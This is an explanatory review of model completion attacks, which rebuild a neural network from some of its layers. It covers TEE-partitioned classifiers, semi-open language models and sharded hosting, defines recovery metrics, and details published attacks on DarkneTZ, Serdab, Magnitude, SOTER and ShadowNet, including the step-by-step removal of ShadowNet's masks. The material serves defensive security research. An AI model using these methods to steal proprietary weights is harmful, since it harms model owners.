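# Model completion attacks: rebuilding a neural network from a subset of its layers

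## What a model completion attack is and who could carry one out

In a model completion attack, someone who has some of a neural network's layers tries to rebuild a working copy of the whole network. The attacker keeps those layers, substitutes something for the missing ones, and trains the result until it performs like the original. The attack threatens anyone who relies on hiding part of a model. App developers lock a few layers inside secure hardware on a phone, some vendors would like to publish most of a language model and keep the rest private, and groups of strangers can run a large model together with one slice on each machine. These arrangements protect the model only if part of it is of little use without the rest. That depends on how much better someone with most of the model can do than an outsider who can only query it.

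### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of simple steps called layers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines a layer as a linear operation followed by a non-linear one. The layer takes in a vector a (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix A, adds a vector B and applies a fixed function g, so its output is g(Aa + B). The entries of A and B are the layer's parameters, loosely called its weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The vectors passed between layers, called activations, change with every input. The network's depth is the number of layers, and its width is the length of the vectors.

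In large language models, "layer" refers to a bigger unit. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens to each token's vector, and the feed-forward block processes each vector separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

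Each block has a residual connection, which adds the block's result to the incoming vector x, so the output is x + u(x), where u is the block's own computation. *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for every layer in its analysis. Because the addition requires vectors of the same width at every boundary, an attacker can replace one run of layers with another without changing the shape of anything else. If a layer is missing, the next one still receives the incoming vector, without the missing layer's contribution.

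Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta, will serve as a running example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8B model 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. A configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B, agrees on the dimensions. The size of a layer follows from these figures:

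- Attention has two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024, or 41.9 million parameters.
- The feed-forward block has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, or 176.2 million.
- Two short normalisation vectors bring the layer to 218.1 million.

Withholding four layers therefore hides 872.4 million parameters. The configuration also lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and separate input and output tables of 525.3 million parameters each, which brings the whole model to 8.03 billion parameters. The four layers are 12.5% of the layers but contain 10.9% of the parameters. From here on, "withheld fraction" means the share of parameters withheld.

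### The gap and what the attacker can see around it

Write the complete model, the victim model, as three functions in sequence:

F(x) = h₂(w(h₁(x)))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the held layers, whose weights the attacker has, and w is the withheld layers. In the running example, h₁ might be layers 1 to 14, w layers 15 to 18, and h₂ layers 19 to 32. The formula has no h₁ if the withheld layers come first, and no h₂ if they come last. The attacker wants to replace w with some ŵ so that the finished copy, h₂(ŵ(h₁(x))), called the surrogate model, can be used in place of F(x).

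The replacement need not resemble w very closely, because the attacker only has to recover the function of the whole network. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker who holds the public layers can retrain them together with the replacement, so that errors in one part make up for errors in another.

The vectors that enter and leave the gap, h₁(x) and w(h₁(x)), are the boundary activations. How many of them the attacker can get without extra access depends on where the gap is. If the last layers are missing, the attacker can compute what enters the gap, and the victim's answers show what comes out. If the first layers are missing, the attacker chooses the input but sees the vectors that come out only if the service returns them or the hardware exposes them. If the gap is in the middle, the attacker can compute what enters but can observe the output of w only after it has passed through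 h₂. The attacker has the weights of h₂, though, and can pass a training signal backwards through it. An attacker who sees both boundary activations can train the substitute separately from the other layers, using a pair of vectors for every token instead of one answer per query.

Attackers may also have other resources, and studies differ in which ones they assume. The most common is public data. Jagielski and colleagues used part of a public set of 1.3 million images, without its labels, to attack a classifier trained on a billion proprietary images. A public base model can be more useful. Many deployed networks are openly available pre-trained models that their owners have adapted to a private task, so an attacker can replace the missing layers with the corresponding layers of the base model. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, give their attacker a public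 model of this kind but limit the number of queries to less than 1% of the size of the victim's training set. Huang and colleagues' attacker starts the missing layers from random numbers. Withholding enough of the network to stop one of these attackers may not stop the other.

The form of the victim's output also matters. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only labels (the winning category), and all 24 Android apps they examined did show the user a label and keep the confidence scores internal. Full scores can reveal much more. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the output matrix of commercial language models through the public interface, without starting from any of the weights. The method works because the scores are computed from a much smaller vector. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the 128,256 scores all derive from a vector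 of 4,096 numbers, so the score vectors from any number of queries span at most 4,096 dimensions. With enough targeted queries, an attacker can find that number and then the matrix. Withholding only this matrix would therefore give a vendor little protection if it returned full scores.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker who wants to use or sell the copy needs it to do the task well. Jagielski and colleagues call this "task accuracy extraction" and consider it the easiest goal, because the copy does not have to reproduce the victim model's mistakes.

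Other attackers want the surrogate to give the same outputs as the victim, right or wrong. The usual measure is fidelity, the rate at which the two models agree on some set of inputs. Fidelity matters when the surrogate is used to prepare further attacks, such as finding slightly altered inputs that will also fool the victim or working out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data. Fidelity conflicts with accuracy wherever the victim is wrong, because the surrogate has to repeat the error. The strictest version of this goal is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input.

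The most demanding goal is to recover the weights themselves, and no number of queries can fully achieve this. In a network whose non-linear step is the common ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplying all the weights into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Reordering the neurons within a layer also changes nothing. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can therefore at best recover the weights up to symmetries of this kind. The layers the attacker already holds remove some of the ambiguity, because a substitute for the missing layers must take its inputs and produce its outputs in the order and scale that the neighbouring layers use, but neurons inside the substitute can still be rescaled and reordered.

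Even functional equivalence is infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values an input feature can take (256 for an ordinary pixel). They also cite a proof that a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth to imitate random deep networks. Trained networks have structure that a learner can exploit, so this proof cannot be used to estimate how much easier the problem is for someone with 28 of 32 layers than for someone with none.

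### Who ends up with part of a model

The oldest main line of research concerns phones and personal computers. When a developer ships a model to a user's device, the user physically controls the machine that runs it and can read its ordinary memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV or Arm's TrustZone, is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Running an entire network inside a TEE can make it about 50 times slower, so designers put a small part of the network there and leave the rest on the graphics processor (GPU).

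Zhang and colleagues sort such designs from 2018 to 2023 into five types. Three withhold whole layers, either the last ones, the first ones, or a random selection from the middle. Of the other two, one withholds the largest individual weights, and the other withholds the non-linear steps and scrambles the remaining weights. The attacker controls the device and sees every weight outside the TEE and a label for each query. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can also infer the architecture. In principle the attacker can also see the activations that pass between GPU and TEE, unless the design disguises them, but the attack in that study trains on labels. The designers aimed to leave the attacker no better off than an outsider who sees only labels, but all five representative designs that Zhang and colleagues attacked fell well short of this. Their analysis excludes side channels,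 which are leaks from the TEE itself through, for example, timing or power use.

Most of those experiments used image classifiers, but the approach has since spread to language models. The 2026 review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* lists two systems from 2024, TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard. Both reorder the rows or columns of a language model's weight matrices and rely on a TEE to make the reordered matrices usable.

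A vendor may also give away part of a model on purpose. Huang and colleagues use the term semi-open model for one in which customers get most of the layers to adapt and the vendor keeps a few behind an interface. The attacker is a customer who has the weights and architecture of the public layers and is allowed to query the rest. If the vendor withholds the first layers, the interface has to return their output vectors because the public layers need them as input. This attacker may therefore see both the inputs and the outputs of the hidden layers in normal use. In the attack that Huang and colleagues describe, the customer collects the victim model's responses to a set of queries, gives the missing layers random starting weights, and trains the entire model on the collected data. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to models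 that run on a customer's own premises.

In sharded hosting, by contrast, a single host holds only a small part of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a large model that many participants train and serve together, none of whom could run it alone. The protocol splits the network into S consecutive stages and assigns each stage to several hosts, which exchange activations only with the neighboring stages. If eight hosts shared Llama 3.1 8B at four layers each, a host in the middle would have 10.9% of the parameters. It would also see the activations entering and leaving its stage, and the architecture, training data and code might all be public.

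One such host is a weak attacker, but it can leave, rejoin under a new name and receive a different stage. Suppose the attacker controls a fraction p of the machines and the protocol runs R copies of each stage. Then the chance of having held any given stage within T time steps is roughly pRT while that number is small, and the chance of having held all S stages is roughly (pRT)ˢ. Long and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes likely once T approaches 1/(pR), which is about ten time steps for an attacker with 1% of the machines when there are ten copies of each stage. Their defence is to keep changing the weights so that stages from different times do not fit together. Without this defence, an attacker who had collected seven of the eight stages would have four layers to replace, as in the running example.

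Theft through hardware can also be incomplete, though the best-documented early case was incomplete in a different way. Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *DeepFreeze*, attacked a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, that was feeding image classifiers to an Intel accelerator. They chilled its memory to −30 °C with an air duster, so that the contents would survive a loss of power, restarted the board from their own memory card and copied out what was left. Encrypting the model file was no protection, because the computer has to decrypt the model before running it. They recovered the architecture every time and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%, and the copies lost at most 0.5% of the original accuracy. The attacker here has every layer, with scattered damage. (The same paper lists an earlier attack, by deliberately induced hardware faults, that did yield only the last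 layer.)

Repairing a worse copy is closer to completion. At the higher error rates reported in earlier studies of memory theft, the copied networks lost up to 70% of their accuracy, and Won and colleagues repaired them by training on the victim's outputs. With a tenth of the original training images, one network recovered to within 4% of the victim's accuracy, while the same architecture trained from scratch on as many images finished 34% below it. Both the salvaged weights and the victim's outputs, which the network trained from scratch did not have, contributed to that gap, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

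### Attacks that resemble completion

Comparing a completion attack with distillation shows how much the attacker gains from holding some of the victim's layers. In distillation, one network trains on the outputs of another, which an attacker can do through an ordinary programming interface (API) without any of the victim's weights. A completion attack often uses the same training procedure but starts from the layers the attacker holds. The black-box baseline is what an attacker achieves by distillation with the same number of queries, and the value of the held layers is only the improvement over that baseline.

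A second related attack targets the user's data. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered users' prompts almost perfectly from the activations inside several language models whose weights are public. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues did similar work on language models whose computation is split between machines. A host in a sharded network could use the same intercepted vectors to attempt both this attack and model completion. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other, because an attacker can recover a prompt from an activation without having learned what the missing layers do.

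The name "model completion" can mislead because it already has an established meaning in vertical federated learning. Researchers usually call the attacks described here model stealing, extraction or recovery. In vertical federated learning, organisations with different information about the same people train a joint model without pooling their data, as a bank and a car-rental company might do to predict risk. Each runs a "bottom model" on its own records, and the one that owns the labels (the outcomes to be predicted) also runs a "top model" that combines the results. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that a participant without labels can add new layers to its own bottom model, train the combination on a few labelled examples, and predict the labels its partner meant to keep private. On a medical image dataset with tens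 of thousands of training samples, 70 labelled examples were enough for an F1 score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. *VMask* (2025) still uses the term in this sense.

The construction is the same as in a completion attack with the last layers missing, but the attacker wants the labels rather than a copy of the joint model, and never needs to query that model. The layers the attacker holds may also contribute less than the original result suggests. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports that bottom models mostly extract features and carry much less information about the labels than the top model.

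## How recovery and protection are measured

To judge an attack, researchers compare the surrogate's test score with the victim's score and with the score of a model that an outsider could build from queries alone. A surrogate that scores 85% could be a near-complete copy of the victim or little better than the outsider's model. Researchers often also need to consider the resources the attack used. They combine these measurements in several ways, which can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

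### Accuracy and fidelity

Write F for the victim, as before, and F̂ for the surrogate. For classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues define the two basic measures as probabilities:

accuracy = Pr[F̂(x) = y], where y is the correct label for input x

fidelity = Pr[F̂(x) = F(x)]

Accuracy and fidelity do not determine each other. If the victim and surrogate are each right on 90% of inputs, both are right on at least 80%, so fidelity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

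Both figures depend on the inputs in the test. An attacker who wants to know whether a record was in the training data needs agreement on natural data, including outliers. An attacker preparing adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that fool a model) needs agreement on altered inputs. Nobody can test every possible input, and Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, researchers therefore estimate fidelity from a sample of inputs.

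An attacker who has to retrain cannot realistically expect 100% fidelity. cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020) describes an experiment in which running the defender's own training procedure twice produced two different models, because of random starting weights, the random order of the training data and small irregularities in GPU arithmetic. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which an attacker with all the training data and settings reached at most 93.4% fidelity. A completion attacker could in principle do better, because many of the surrogate's weights are copied from the victim.

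Zhang and colleagues add a third measure, attack success rate, which is the percentage of adversarial examples built on the surrogate that also fool the victim. When they varied the number of queries, larger surrogate networks had higher fidelity, but the surrogate with the victim's architecture had the highest attack success rate.

### Comparing a surrogate with two baselines

Raw accuracy does not show how much the held layers contributed. For that, Zhang and colleagues run the same attack without them. Their black-box attacker starts from the weights of a public model that resembles the victim, so the baseline already includes the benefit of that model. At the other end, the full-exposure attacker simply uses the victim's weights. Their main summary figure is

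relative accuracy = surrogate accuracy ÷ black-box baseline

A value of 1 means that the held layers gave the attacker no advantage. There is no fixed value for complete theft, because the maximum depends on how well the outsider does on that task. A second measure fixes both ends of the scale:

share of gap closed = (surrogate accuracy − black-box baseline) ÷ (full-exposure baseline − black-box baseline)

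This is 0 when the surrogate is no better than the outsider's and 1 when it is as good as the victim. The following numbers are invented to show how far the two measures can diverge.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 20% | 45% |
| Full-exposure baseline | 90% | 90% |
| Surrogate accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Relative accuracy | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Share of gap closed | 57% | 89% |

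Each attacker gains 40 percentage points from the held layers. Only attack B produces a usable replacement for the victim, but relative accuracy makes attack A look much more serious. The share of the gap is therefore the better guide here for an owner who worries about theft.

The black-box baseline varies widely between real tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, it was 15–24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and 45–49% on UTKFace, where the network sorts faces into four racial categories. Part of the difference comes from random guessing, which gets 10% right with ten equally common categories and 25% with four. For one of the networks, VGG16, an attacker with every layer has a relative accuracy of 6.4 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on UTKFace. An average relative accuracy across datasets is therefore hard to interpret without the average for an attacker with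 every layer, which was about 4.3.

The choice of test data can change the baseline even when the task stays the same. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) studies a related problem, recovering users' text from split language models. Changing the type of text changed both the attacker's recovery rate and the baseline, so the study also reports how far recovery exceeded the baseline for each type.

### The recovery ratio

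Language models face many tests with different scoring rules, and Huang and colleagues put these on a common scale by dividing by the victim's score. If I is the set of withheld layers,

R(I) = E[surrogate's score] ÷ E[victim's score]

where E means an average. The numerator averages over test questions, over the sets of victim responses that the attacker might collect, and over the random starting weights of the missing layers. The recovery ratio measures how much of the victim's performance the attacker ends up with, whether or not the held layers deserve the credit. In the invented example it is 0.67 for attack A and 0.94 for attack B.

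A ratio well above zero can still mean that the attacker recovered nothing. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores about 25%, so if the victim scores 70%, a surrogate that guesses has a recovery ratio of 0.36. Averaging over random starts makes the defence look stronger, because a real attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best copy.

### The cost of an equivalent model

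The measures so far fix the attacker's resources and look at the quality of the copy. Long and colleagues do the reverse. They fix the quality and compare costs:

excludability ratio = compute to obtain an equivalent model by attack ÷ compute to train the original

The excludability ratio is the computing an attacker needs to obtain an equivalent model, divided by the computing used to train the original. "Equivalent" means within a chosen tolerance on a chosen performance measure, such as a difference of 0.5 in perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The attacker's computing includes any needed to take part in the shared network as well as the training afterwards. The ratio is 1 for someone who trains an equivalent model from scratch using open code and data, and 0 for someone who breaks in and copies all the weights. If an attacker freezes a large set of the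 layers they hold and trains only the others, using a fraction α of the original compute, the ratio is α.

Long and colleagues consider a ratio above 0.1 very likely to be out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions. Whether it is depends on how much the original training cost. A tenth of a $100 million training run is $10 million, which would deter most people. But Jagielski and colleagues mention a Google model with 340 million parameters that took $61,000 of hardware to train, and a tenth of that is $6,100.

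The definition also assumes the best possible attack, but an experiment can only try particular attacks. A measured ratio, such as the 0.6 or so that Long and colleagues report for their own defence, is therefore an upper limit that a better attack could lower. The ratio also lacks a black-box baseline. Suppose an outsider could distil an equivalent model using 30% of the original compute. An attacker who had most of the layers and still needed 30% would have gained nothing from them, although a ratio of 0.3 looks like a partial success.

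### Cases where the scores mislead

On some tasks, a fine-tuned victim is barely better than its public base model. If the base model scores 68% and the victim 70%, an attacker who only downloads the base model has a recovery ratio of 0.97 without having any of the victim's layers.

The share of the gap closed avoids this error in principle, because the black-box baseline would also be at least 68%. But the gap is then at most two points, and the standard error of a single score on a 1,000-question test is about 1.5 points, so the computed share could easily fall below zero or above 100%. A more informative test would use only inputs where the victim and the base model disagree, and count how often the surrogate agrees with the victim. If there are very few such inputs, the owner had little to protect on that task.

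A surrogate can match the victim on multiple-choice tests and still be unable to write a long answer. A multiple-choice question may need only one correct token, whereas a long answer needs hundreds in a row, each depending on the ones before it. Suppose the victim picks an acceptable token 99.9% of the time and the surrogate 99%, and that a single bad token spoils the answer. The two would score almost the same on one-token questions, but on 500-token answers the victim would succeed 61% of the time and the surrogate 0.7%. This exaggerates the effect, because real models can recover from some mistakes. Even so, a recovery ratio based mainly on multiple-choice tests could greatly overstate how useful the surrogate is to an attacker who wants a chatbot or a coding assistant. Perplexity does not measure this weakness either, because it scores each prediction given the true preceding text, so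 the model never has to continue from its own errors. Evaluations therefore need to test long generation separately and report its own recovery ratio.

A small query budget can make held layers look more valuable than they are. Consider another invented case, with a victim that scores 90%:

| | 500 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 20% | 75% |
| Attacker with held layers | 80% | 88% |
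| Relative accuracy | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Share of gap closed | 86% | 87% |

With more queries, the advantage from the held layers falls from 60 points to 13. Relative accuracy drops sharply, but the share of the gap closed barely changes, because the gap shrinks along with the advantage. Neither figure is adequate when measured at a single query budget. It would be better to plot both attackers' accuracy against the number of queries, which would show how many fewer queries an attacker with the held layers needs to reach the same accuracy.

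Zhang and colleagues' 1% limit on queries means under 500 for CIFAR-10, which they defend as realistic and in line with earlier work. However, someone who owns the phone on which a model runs may be able to query it for as long as they have suitable inputs. Zhang and colleagues did test budgets from 50 to 30,000 queries, but only to compare their own defence with a fully shielded model, so it is unclear how much of the advantage they found against older designs would remain at 30,000 queries.

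A baseline can also be low because the outsider uses an inefficient method. Jagielski and colleagues reported that their learning-based attacks needed 16 times fewer queries than earlier techniques. An improvement of that size would raise the black-box baseline at a given query budget, even if the victim and the layers it exposes stayed the same.

### The smallest set that is enough to withhold

The owner of a partly open model wants to publish as much as possible without making theft much easier. Huang and colleagues state this as a formal problem. Let [L] be the set of all L layers, so that R([L]) is the recovery ratio when the owner withholds everything. Given a tolerance ε greater than zero, what is the smallest withheld set I for which

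R(I) ≤ (1 + ε) × R([L])?

If an attacker with none of the layers reaches 40% of the victim's score and ε is 0.1, the owner must withhold enough layers that an attacker with the published ones reaches at most 44%.

The victim's score cancels from both sides, so the condition limits relative accuracy to 1 + ε and has the same weakness. With the baselines from the first invented example and ε = 0.1, one attacker could rise from 20% to 22%, closing 3% of the gap, and the other from 45% to 49.5%, closing 10%. Zhang and colleagues pose a similar problem for secure hardware but limit the absolute difference from the black-box baseline. They also minimise the share of computation inside the trusted execution environment instead of the number of withheld layers.

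Testing every possible set of withheld layers is impractical, because a 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion of them and measuring R(I) for even one means running the attack several times. Huang and colleagues consider only sets that start at the input, and use the attacker's error before any training to estimate how difficult recovery would be.

Even an exact solution would guarantee only that the published layers add little to what an outsider can already do with black-box access, which may be a great deal. Suppose distillation gets an outsider to 69% on a test where the victim scores 75%. R([L]) is then 0.92, and with ε = 0.1 the limit on the recovery ratio is 1.01. A perfect copy has a recovery ratio of 1, so the owner could publish every layer and still meet the condition.

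The guarantee also covers only the attacker in the definition. R([L]) measures the result for an attacker who trains all the layers of a language model from random weights on the victim's responses, whereas a real outsider would probably start from a public model. The definition assumes that the attacker's training data and the test questions come from the same distribution, so the guarantee does not cover performance on other kinds of question.

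A model can still leak information at parity. Zhang and colleagues say they do not try to stop leakage through the labels the victim returns. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* found the widths of five OpenAI models even though OpenAI had withheld every layer, and the company confirmed the widths.

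## Attacks on networks split between a secure enclave and a GPU

Zhang and colleagues tested five secure-hardware designs and found that an attacker could usually close most of the gap between the black-box baseline and a full copy of the model. They attacked small image classifiers, and a later test on language models had much more mixed results.

### Why designers split networks

Running a whole model inside a TEE is slow because the TEE on an ordinary device belongs to the main processor. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that such a TEE multiplies large matrices much more slowly than a GPU and loses further time moving data through protected memory. The slowdown is usually put at up to 50 times. Zhang and colleagues measured it on a desktop computer with Intel SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080. AlexNet, an early image classifier, processed 495 images a second on the GPU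 and 6.6 in the enclave, and VGG16 fell from 103 to 1.6. Across three networks, the slowdown ranged from about 38 to 76 times, and no network running in the enclave came close to the 30 images a second that they treat as the minimum for real-time use.

Language models can slow down even more inside a TEE. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports an average inference slowdown of 112 times. Small devices also run out of protected memory. The two boards used in *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang et al., 2025) had 64 MB and 32 MB of it, even after the researchers had enlarged it. Some data-centre GPUs have their own TEE, but *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) puts the price of one such card, Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024, over 15 times that of a consumer RTX 4090, which has no TEE.

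Splitting the network avoids most of this overhead, but it is safe only if the exposed layers reveal little more than a black-box interface would. Designers tested this by keeping the exposed layers and retraining the rest, and reported accuracy close to a black-box attacker's. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker in the DarkneTZ and Magnitude tests did not start from a public pre-trained model or use public data, though a real attacker could do both.

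### The five designs

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 papers and set aside five that did not fit their threat model (three of these, for example, could not defend against model theft at all). The other ten make up the five families described earlier. The researchers chose one system from each, with settings based on the original papers:

- **DarkneTZ** hides the last layers. In the test, the TEE held only the final classification layer.
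- **Serdab** hides the first layers, here the first four.
- **Magnitude** hides the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the ReLU steps.
- **SOTER** hides a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the weights of the others by a number to conceal their true values.
- **ShadowNet** keeps the ReLU steps in the TEE and puts all the convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) on the GPU in scrambled form.

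These settings hide very different amounts of the network. ResNet18, one of the networks in the study, has about 11.2 million parameters when it sorts images into 100 categories. Its last layer, which DarkneTZ withholds, has 512 × 100 weights and 100 biases, or 51,300 parameters, which is under 0.5% of the total. ShadowNet arguably withholds no convolutional weights, since all of them are on the GPU and only the scrambling is secret.

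### How the attack works

The attacker first builds a starting surrogate, in three steps:

1. Infer the victim's architecture from the exposed part and the outputs, using existing techniques.
2. Download a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
3. Overwrite its weights with the victim's wherever the victim's are exposed.

In the earlier notation, ŵ starts as the public base model's version of w. The attacker then sends images to the victim, records the label it returns for each, and trains the surrogate on those pairs. This last stage is an ordinary distillation attack, and the study uses an existing implementation called Knockoff Nets. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 categories, the 1% limit on queries allows at most five images per category. For UTKFace, it allows fewer than 200 images in total.

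The black-box attacker skips only the third step, so the difference between the two results is the value of the exposed weights.

ShadowNet needs an extra stage, because its exposed weights are scrambled. The defender draws a small set of random masks, adds one of them to each filter in a layer, appends the masks themselves to the list, and shuffles everything. A layer with 64 filters becomes a list of 77 items, 13 of which are masks. The attacker subtracts every item from every other, which for 77 items means 2,926 pairs. If one item is a filter plus a mask and the other is the same mask, the difference is the original filter:

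(w + f) − f = w

If two filters share a mask, the mask cancels and leaves the difference between the filters. Otherwise, some mask remains. Masks vary much more than real filters do, so a variance threshold of 0.01 identifies the pairs in which the mask has cancelled.

The attacker now has the filters but not their order. To recover the order, the attacker compares each filter with those in the same layer of the public model and gives it the position of the closest match. This put more than 95% of the filters in the right place. It works because fine-tuning had changed most filters only slightly, so it should fail against a model that was not fine-tuned from a public one.

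### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments covered AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, UTKFace and STL-10, a smaller set with ten categories. That gives 12 combinations for each design. The table shows the relative accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report, next to the share of the gap closed, which is calculated from the same 12 results.

| Design | Relative accuracy | Share of gap closed, average | Lowest and highest |
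|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 90% | 67–99% |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 90% | 66–99% |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 85% | 43–97% |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 79% | 25–99% |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 89% | 34–100% |
| Full exposure | 4.28 | 100% | – |

The average of 4.28 for ShadowNet looks like a mistake. Its 12 individual results average 3.98, so the attack on it did not quite match full exposure. The other averages follow from the individual results. Even an owner who knew in advance which of the five designs would work best for each network and dataset would have left the attacker with about 3.5 times the outsider's accuracy.

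ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 is a good case to work through. The outsider reached 15.41%, the attacker on DarkneTZ 70.11%, and an attacker with every weight 81.63%. The share of the gap closed is

(70.11 − 15.41) ÷ (81.63 − 15.41) = 54.70 ÷ 66.22 = 83%

and the relative accuracy is 4.5. The attacker had no victim weights for the last layer and at most 500 labelled images from which to learn it. That was probably enough because the held layers had already done the hard part. They turn each image into a list of 512 numbers, and the victim's training had arranged those lists so that a single linear layer could tell the categories apart. A handful of examples per category then shows roughly where each one lies.

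The early layers seem even easier to replace on this task. Against Serdab, the attacker reached 78.01%, closing 95% of the gap. The first layers of an image classifier mostly detect edges, colours and textures, as do those of a public model, so the public layers are likely to be close substitutes. The attacker reached 79.28% against SOTER, even though SOTER hid far more of the network than DarkneTZ.

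The full-exposure baseline is slightly inconsistent in this case. A copy of every weight should agree with the victim on every image, but the reported fidelity is 95.40%, and the copy's accuracy is higher than the 79.94% listed for the victim. Perhaps the researchers trained the copy further or took the figures from different runs. Using 79.94% as the upper end would put the share of the gap closed at 85%, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

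By the other measures the surrogates were also close to their victims. With DarkneTZ protecting the same ResNet18, the surrogate agreed with the victim on 76% of images, against 15% for the outsider's model. Adversarial examples built on it fooled the victim 99.7% of the time, against 26%. An attacker who wants a copy for preparing further attacks may not need to improve on that. (For Serdab, the published success rates for adversarial examples simply repeat the fidelity figures, so they are best ignored.)

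The attack did not always work this well. With AlexNet on STL-10, the attacker closed only 36% of the gap against SOTER and 34% against ShadowNet. With AlexNet on UTKFace, the attacker closed 25% against SOTER. Two other networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, gave similar averages, with two exceptions, both when Magnitude protected ResNet34. On CIFAR-10 the attacker scored 14.31%, hardly better than the outsider's 12.07%, and on UTKFace the attacker did no better than the outsider. On CIFAR-100, with the same network and design, the attacker scored 74.68% out of a possible 80.85%. Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation. Scores so close to random guessing may mean that the training run failed, in which case a persistent attacker would change the settings and try again. Whatever the cause, an owner would find it hard to rely on protection that works on one dataset but not on a similar one.

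### The outsider may have been too weak

These results depend heavily on the black-box baseline, which seems too low. Across the five networks, the outsider scored 11–24% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10%. Someone who fine-tunes a good public model on 500 labelled images should normally do much better.

Other results in the same study are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues also attacked TEESlice, their own replacement design, which exposes no weights trained on private data, so an attacker is in much the same position as an outsider. For ResNet34 on STL-10, one such attacker, starting from a model with the victim's original architecture, reached 42.02%, compared with a black-box baseline of 20.77%.

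The outsider's score also varies between studies with similar setups. Zhang and colleagues ran a small test on BART, a language model, with SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Their outsider scored 50.92%, about the same as guessing. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used the same model and task, also limited the attacker's data to under 1% of the training set, and reported 73.62% for its outsider. Its attackers had correct labels instead of the victim's answers, but those answers are nearly as good because the victim is right about 93% of the time.

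A stronger outsider would change some conclusions more than others. For DarkneTZ with ResNet34 on STL-10, the attacker scored 86.74%, and an attacker with every weight scored 88.29%. If the outsider's accuracy rose from 20.77% to 42.02%, the attacker would be 2.1 times as accurate as the outsider instead of 4.2 times, and its lead would fall from 66 points to 45. But it would still close 97% of the gap between the outsider and an attacker with every weight, down from 98%. So the finding that these designs allow a near-complete copy looks solid, but the claim that exposed layers make an attacker four times as accurate does not seem safe to generalize.

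### How far the results carry

All the victims had a public base model that the attacker could identify. This probably matters less for DarkneTZ than for the other designs. A public model's last layer sorts images into that model's own categories, so the attacker has to train a new one for the victim's task, and the attack should still work if the owner trained the victim from scratch. The attacks on Serdab and SOTER use the public model's layers in place of the hidden ones, and the attack on ShadowNet needs the public model to put the filters in order. Zhang and colleagues did not run these attacks without a public model, so it is unknown how much worse they would perform.

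The attack could have been stronger if it had used the boundary activations. *TBNet* (2024) notes that designs like DarkneTZ may expose these activations on both sides of the hidden layers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests on more networks and found relative accuracies of 3.85 to 4.56 for the five families, against 4.57 for full exposure. But they belong to the same group as the original study and used the same method. Sun and colleagues, from a different university, ran the attack on DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude and ShadowNet. They used ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and the compact network MobileNetV2, and replaced UTKFace with Tiny-ImageNet. Their own design, TensorShield, held the attacker to 1.03 times the black-box baseline. Compared with DarkneTZ and Serdab, it lowered the attacker's accuracy by 28.5% on average and 46% at most.

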